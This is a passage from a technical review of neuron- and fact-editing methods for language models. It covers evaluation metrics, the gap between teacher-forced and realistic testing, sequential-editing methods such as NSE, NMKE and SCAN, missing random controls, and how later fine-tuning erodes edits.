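Activation and behaviour need separate checks because either can change without the other. Self-repair in later layers can cancel the effect of a new activation, and an edit to a neuron's outgoing weights can change the output without changing the activation. The editor checks the activation by running the edited network on the edit input and measuring the neuron's value. A visualisation of what the neuron responds to can change while the network's behaviour stays the same, so it does not prove that the edit worked.

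In the example network, suppose D = (3, 2, 1) is another version of A, and B and C are unrelated to it. On D, h1 is 1 and h2 is 3, so g is 2.5. The table compares two edits that both set g to 4 on A.

| Edit | g on A | g on D | g on B | g on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight from h1 to g raised by 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Weight from h2 to g raised by 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

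The edit to h1's weight carries over only weakly to D, where it raises g by 0.5 instead of 1. Whether the edit seems harmless depends on the test input, since checking only B would show no side effect but checking only C would make the other edit look better.

### Success, generalisation and locality

Researchers who edit facts in language models usually report three scores. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, define the first as

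reliability = average of 1[argmax P*(o | p) = o*]

where p is the edited question, o* is the new answer and P* gives the edited model's probabilities. The bracket counts 1 if the model's top answer is the new one and 0 if it isn't. Generality, or generalisation, is the same average over reworded questions. Locality compares the edited model with the original model, P, on unrelated questions:

locality = average of 1[argmax P*(o | p) = argmax P(o | p)]

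All three scores concern answers, so none of them shows whether a neuron's activation changed.

Papers also define success differently. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts an edit on the CounterFact questions as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would give neither. A model that has stopped working can therefore score about 50% by chance. Llama 3 8B scored 64.40% on this measure after 2,000 edits with ROME, but when asked to complete a sentence about an actress's mother tongue, it wrote a long string of unconnected words, mostly "Antarctica" and "Munich".

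A high generalisation score is convincing only if locality is also high. A model that answered "Rome" to every question would get a perfect generalisation score for an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, however the tester worded the question.

Locality has the opposite weakness, because a method can score well by changing almost nothing. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module and leaves the model's weights unchanged, had a locality of 99.80% in one comparison in *SCAN*, but only 0.80% of its edits carried over to reworded questions. Locality as defined above also doesn't count changes that leave the top answer in place, so an edit could cut the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 40% without affecting the score. For these reasons, many papers add tests of general skills, such as school mathematics or academic knowledge.

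### *The Mirage of Model Editing*

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual test with one closer to ordinary use. They built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three public question sets. They edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, so every edit corrected a real mistake, whereas CounterFact edits insert false facts. They also used 10,000 questions each from ZsRE and CounterFact. They tested six editing methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting from the original model for each edit.

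The two tests differed in four ways.

| Part of the test | Usual test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | An instruction followed by the question |
| Earlier tokens of the answer | The tester supplies the correct ones | The model continues from its own |
| End of the answer | At the length of the correct answer | Where the model stops, for example at a full stop |
| Marking | Share of tokens that match | Another language model marks the whole answer right or wrong |

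Supplying the correct earlier tokens is called teacher forcing. Suppose the correct answer has three tokens and the model gets the first one wrong. With teacher forcing, the tester replaces that token with the correct one before the model predicts the second, so the model can still get the other two right and score 67%. In ordinary use, the wrong token stays in place, and the rest of the answer is usually wrong too.

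The next table gives the average scores, in percent, across the methods and models.

| Question set | Edited questions, usual test | Edited questions, stricter test | Reworded questions, usual test | Reworded questions, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the QAEdit average for Llama 2 alone. Scores also fell steeply on the two older question sets, so most of the drop came from the test conditions rather than from harder questions.

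To find out which conditions mattered, Yang and colleagues varied them one at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results are arranged here from the least strict test to the strictest, with each row adding one condition to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE, like GRACE, stores edits in an added module.

| Conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
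|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| With whole answers marked | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| With the model deciding when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0 | 10.8 |

For FT-M, ROME and MEMIT, the largest single drop in score came from letting the model decide when to stop. The edited models often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by writing more. One kept repeating the name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, and another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". The strict score therefore penalizes both failing to learn the new answer and failing to stop after giving it. Llama 3 8B is a base model and tends to keep writing after an answer even without an edit, so the edits may not have caused all of the drop.

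The usual test clearly overstates success, by an amount that depends on the editing method. GRACE and WISE nearly matched the other methods on the usual test but did far worse on the stricter one. Checking a neuron edit by the probability of a single next word involves several of the same simplifications, so an editor who does this should also read what the model writes.

### Controls for a claim about relevance

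A good score on a strict test shows that an edit worked, but not that relevance helped to choose the neurons. That claim needs three comparisons:

- the same kind of edit to randomly chosen neurons, with the same number in each layer
- the same kind of edit to the neurons with the highest activations, ignoring their effect on the output
- a weight change of equal size somewhere else in the network

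The example network shows why each one matters. On A, raising the weight from either h1 or h2 by 0.5 raises g to 4, so a random choice between them always succeeds. Any advantage of choosing by relevance would have to appear on other inputs. Activation alone cannot distinguish h1, h2 and k, which are all 2 on A, but their relevances to g are 2, 1 and 0, and k has no effect on g. Size matters because a larger change can have larger effects wherever it is made, and the relevance-guided edit has twice the sum of squares of the minimum-norm update to both of g's incoming weights.

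A random neuron may need a larger weight change to reach its target activation, so a random edit of the same size as the relevance-guided edit can fail simply because it is too small. A fair study would run the random edits twice, once with the same size as the guided edit and once with the same target activation.

Some of the studies described earlier used some of these controls. FiNE's tests, the refusal experiment of Eswar and colleagues, and the repetition-loop study all included random comparisons. The repetition-loop study also matched the size and type of edit. Eswar and colleagues also compared relevance with mean activation, but only for deleting rows. No known study applies all three controls to an edit that changes a chosen neuron's activation through its incoming weights.

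### Many edits in a row

Testing edits one at a time misses damage that builds up over many edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit corrections one after another, success on the stricter test averaged 9.3% across the six methods. Most of that average came from FT-M, which reached 40.5%, while ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. But FT-M preserved only 0.4% to 20.4% of unrelated answers, depending on the model. In a shorter test with five batches of 20 edits, MEMIT's first batch worked well initially but lost much of its effect as more batches were added. Later batches were also less successful from the start.

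Three methods are meant to prevent this by editing fewer units. Each selects those units differently, and the comparisons with competing methods come from each method's own paper.

#### Neuron-level sequential editing

NSE, a method from Jiang and colleagues, changes the outgoing weights of selected neurons. For each fact, it ranks a layer's neurons by the absolute value of their activation, without using a gradient, and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total. Even after many edits, NSE calculates the target layer output using the original model's weights, a step Jiang and colleagues call weights rewinding. It repeats the update for any fact whose layer output is still too far from the target.

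After NSE made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the new answer was more probable than the old one 96.14% of the time, and the model preserved 87.66% of nearby facts, compared with 89.48% before editing. In its own paper, AlphaEdit scored 98.90% and 67.88% on these two measures, with the same number and size of batches. The two papers give identical figures for MEMIT, which makes this comparison more reliable than most. NSE's results for two competing methods, MALMEN and DAFNeT, need more caution because the table has exactly the same numbers for GPT-J as for Llama 3, which is probably a copying error.

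Jiang and colleagues removed one part of NSE at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows how much each removal changed the results on Llama 3, in percentage points.

| Part removed | New answer preferred | Reworded questions | Nearby facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rewinding | +2.76 | +12.76 | −11.06 |
| Neuron selection | −0.14 | −1.29 | +0.02 |

Neuron selection made little difference. In all three models tested, editing every neuron in the layers instead of only the selected ones lowered these scores by at most 2.6 points and preserved slightly more nearby facts. Most of the protection came from rewinding. Without it, the new answers spread to more reworded questions but also to more questions where they were wrong, so a high generalisation score can be misleading.

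They also tried choosing neurons by weight size and by contribution to the layer's output. On Llama 3, these methods scored 95.87% and 95.93% for preferring the new answer, against 96.14% for choosing by activation. Editing all the neurons scored 96.00%, so the test could not have shown much difference between selection rules. They did not test randomly chosen neurons.

The choice of layers had a larger effect. Moving the edits from layers 4–8 to layers 27–31 lowered the success score from 96.14% to 86.43%, even though consecutive edits shared fewer neurons in the later layers.

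#### NMKE

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Less, Achieve More*, come closer to relevance guidance. Their method, NMKE, scores a neuron by how much extra activity from it would raise the log probability of the answer y:

importance = log p(y | x + λ·s) − log p(y | x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, s is what the neuron adds to it, and λ sets the size of the disturbance. The score counts the neuron's direct effect on the answer but leaves out its effects through later layers. NMKE keeps neurons that score above zero on many prompts or very highly on at least one. The number it keeps depends on how evenly the scores are spread. It then applies an AlphaEdit update only to those neurons' outgoing weights.

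NMKE is therefore AlphaEdit with a relevance-based mask, so comparing them tests the effect of the mask. The table gives success and locality percentages for ZsRE edits made one at a time to Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Edits | AlphaEdit, success | AlphaEdit, locality | NMKE, success | NMKE, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 97 | 93 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 58 | 95 | 77 |
| 2,000 | 32 | 6 | 94 | 71 |
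| 5,000 | 2 | 0 | 86 | 59 |

The mask slightly reduced success at first but later prevented a collapse. Accuracy on school mathematics problems still fell from 64% after 3,000 edits to 40% after 5,000, but with AlphaEdit it had already reached zero by 3,000. The benefit was much smaller in other models. After 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL, success was 90% with NMKE and 89% with AlphaEdit.

Part of AlphaEdit's collapse comes from making the edits one at a time. When Liu and colleagues used batches of four, AlphaEdit's success after 2,000 edits was 68%, compared with 90% for NMKE. The AlphaEdit paper used batches of 100 and reported no such collapse after 2,000 edits.

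The comparison doesn't show whether the mask had to be based on relevance. NMKE edits between 6,072 and 7,320 neurons in each chosen layer, roughly half of the layer's 14,336. A random mask of the same size would also halve the number of weights each edit can disturb, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They did try scaling each neuron's update by its importance score instead of using a yes-or-no mask. After 2,000 edits, the scaled updates achieved 72% success but only 19% locality. This suggests that much of the protection comes from leaving some neurons completely unchanged.

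Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They edited only the neurons that met both of NMKE's criteria, and then only those that met one. After 2,000 edits, editing the first set gave 80% locality and 75% success, and editing the second gave 78% locality and 85% success. Locality was higher and success lower than with the full mask in both cases. Both sets are smaller than the full mask, so the trade-off could be due only to the number of neurons edited, not to what those neurons do.

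#### SCAN

*SCAN* uses relevance but leaves the model's weights unchanged. It represents each MLP block with a transcoder and uses activation times gradient to trace which of the transcoder's features led to the old answer. It keeps the important features that are active at the subject's last token and changes their outgoing vectors by gradient steps until the model gives the new answer. The resulting change in the block's output becomes a steering vector.

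SCAN applies the steering vector only when a new prompt activates a similar set of features. It measures similarity by dividing the number of features the two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each set has 30 features and they share 12, the similarity is 12/48 = 0.25, which is the threshold.

The table gives the results, in percent, on CounterFact after 1,000 edits to Llama 3.2 1B. RECT limits which weights an update can change, and MELO stores edits in added modules.

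| Method | Reliability | Reworded questions | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.25 | 11.05 | 1.90 |
| RECT | 2.30 | 4.10 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.30 | 42.95 | 23.70 |
| GRACE | 100 | 0.80 | 99.80 |
| MELO | 91.60 | 62.15 | 50.90 |
| SCAN | 99.10 | 82.60 | 92.40 |

SCAN was the only method with high scores in all three columns, and it had similar results on three larger models. But its locality mostly reflects how well the threshold works. In a separate test, the threshold correctly separated edited questions from unrelated ones 92.1% of the time in Gemma 2 2B and 93.1% in Qwen3 8B, close to SCAN's locality scores of 91.97% and 92.95%. When the threshold keeps the steering vector off, the model is unchanged, so these results don't show that changing a few relevant features has few side effects. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the selected features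 with random ones.

Comparing results across these papers is risky because the same method can score very differently in each. On ZsRE, MEMIT's success was 34.62% after 2,000 edits in the NSE paper, but 1.19% after 1,000 edits in *SCAN*. Both papers used batches of 100 and an 8-billion-weight Llama model, though the Llama versions differed. Authors usually know how to tune their own method better than its competitors, so an independent comparison under the stricter conditions of the Mirage study would be more informative.

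### Whether later training undoes an edit

People often fine-tune a model after editing it, and this can weaken the edits even if the new training data is unrelated to them. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports tests that edited facts in GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2, then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions. Edit success fell in nearly all cases. It fell most, from 93.23% to 50.45%, in Llama 2 with 1,000 ZsRE edits made by AlphaEdit. With another method, MEND, fine-tuning removed a larger share of the edits when there were more of them. In a few cases, edit success held steady or rose. For example, fine-tuning all the weights of GPT2-XL after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised it by 3.37 points.

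The drop from 93.23% came from LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The edited weights therefore did not change, but the added matrices overrode them. The paper's explanation is that AlphaEdit stores new facts in directions that existing facts hardly use, and later training can use those directions too.

An edit's side effects can also cause later training to undo it. In the example, raising the weight from h1 to g to 1.5 changes g on C from 4 to 6. Suppose later training data include C with the original answer of 4. The minimum-norm update to g's incoming weights is then −2·(4, 0)/16 = (−0.5, 0), which returns the weight to 1 and g on A to 3. Training on B would not undo the edit, because the edit did not change g on B.

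Wen (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning erased edited facts much more easily than facts learned in the original training. Freezing the layers associated with the edited facts significantly improved retention of the edits. Similarly, fine-tuning easily reversed most of RMU's effect.

A neuron's activation can still change if only the edited weights are frozen. With g's incoming weights fixed at 1.5 and 0.5, training can still bring g on C down to 4 by lowering the weight from x1 to h1 from 1 to 2/3. On A, h1 then falls from 2 to 1 and g falls to 2.5, below its value before the edit. To keep g's activation on A exactly the same, the editor would have to freeze all of g's upstream weights, which for a neuron in a late layer means most of the network. Both fine-tuning studies measured answers to edited facts, so how long a change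 to a single neuron's activation survives further training is still an open question.
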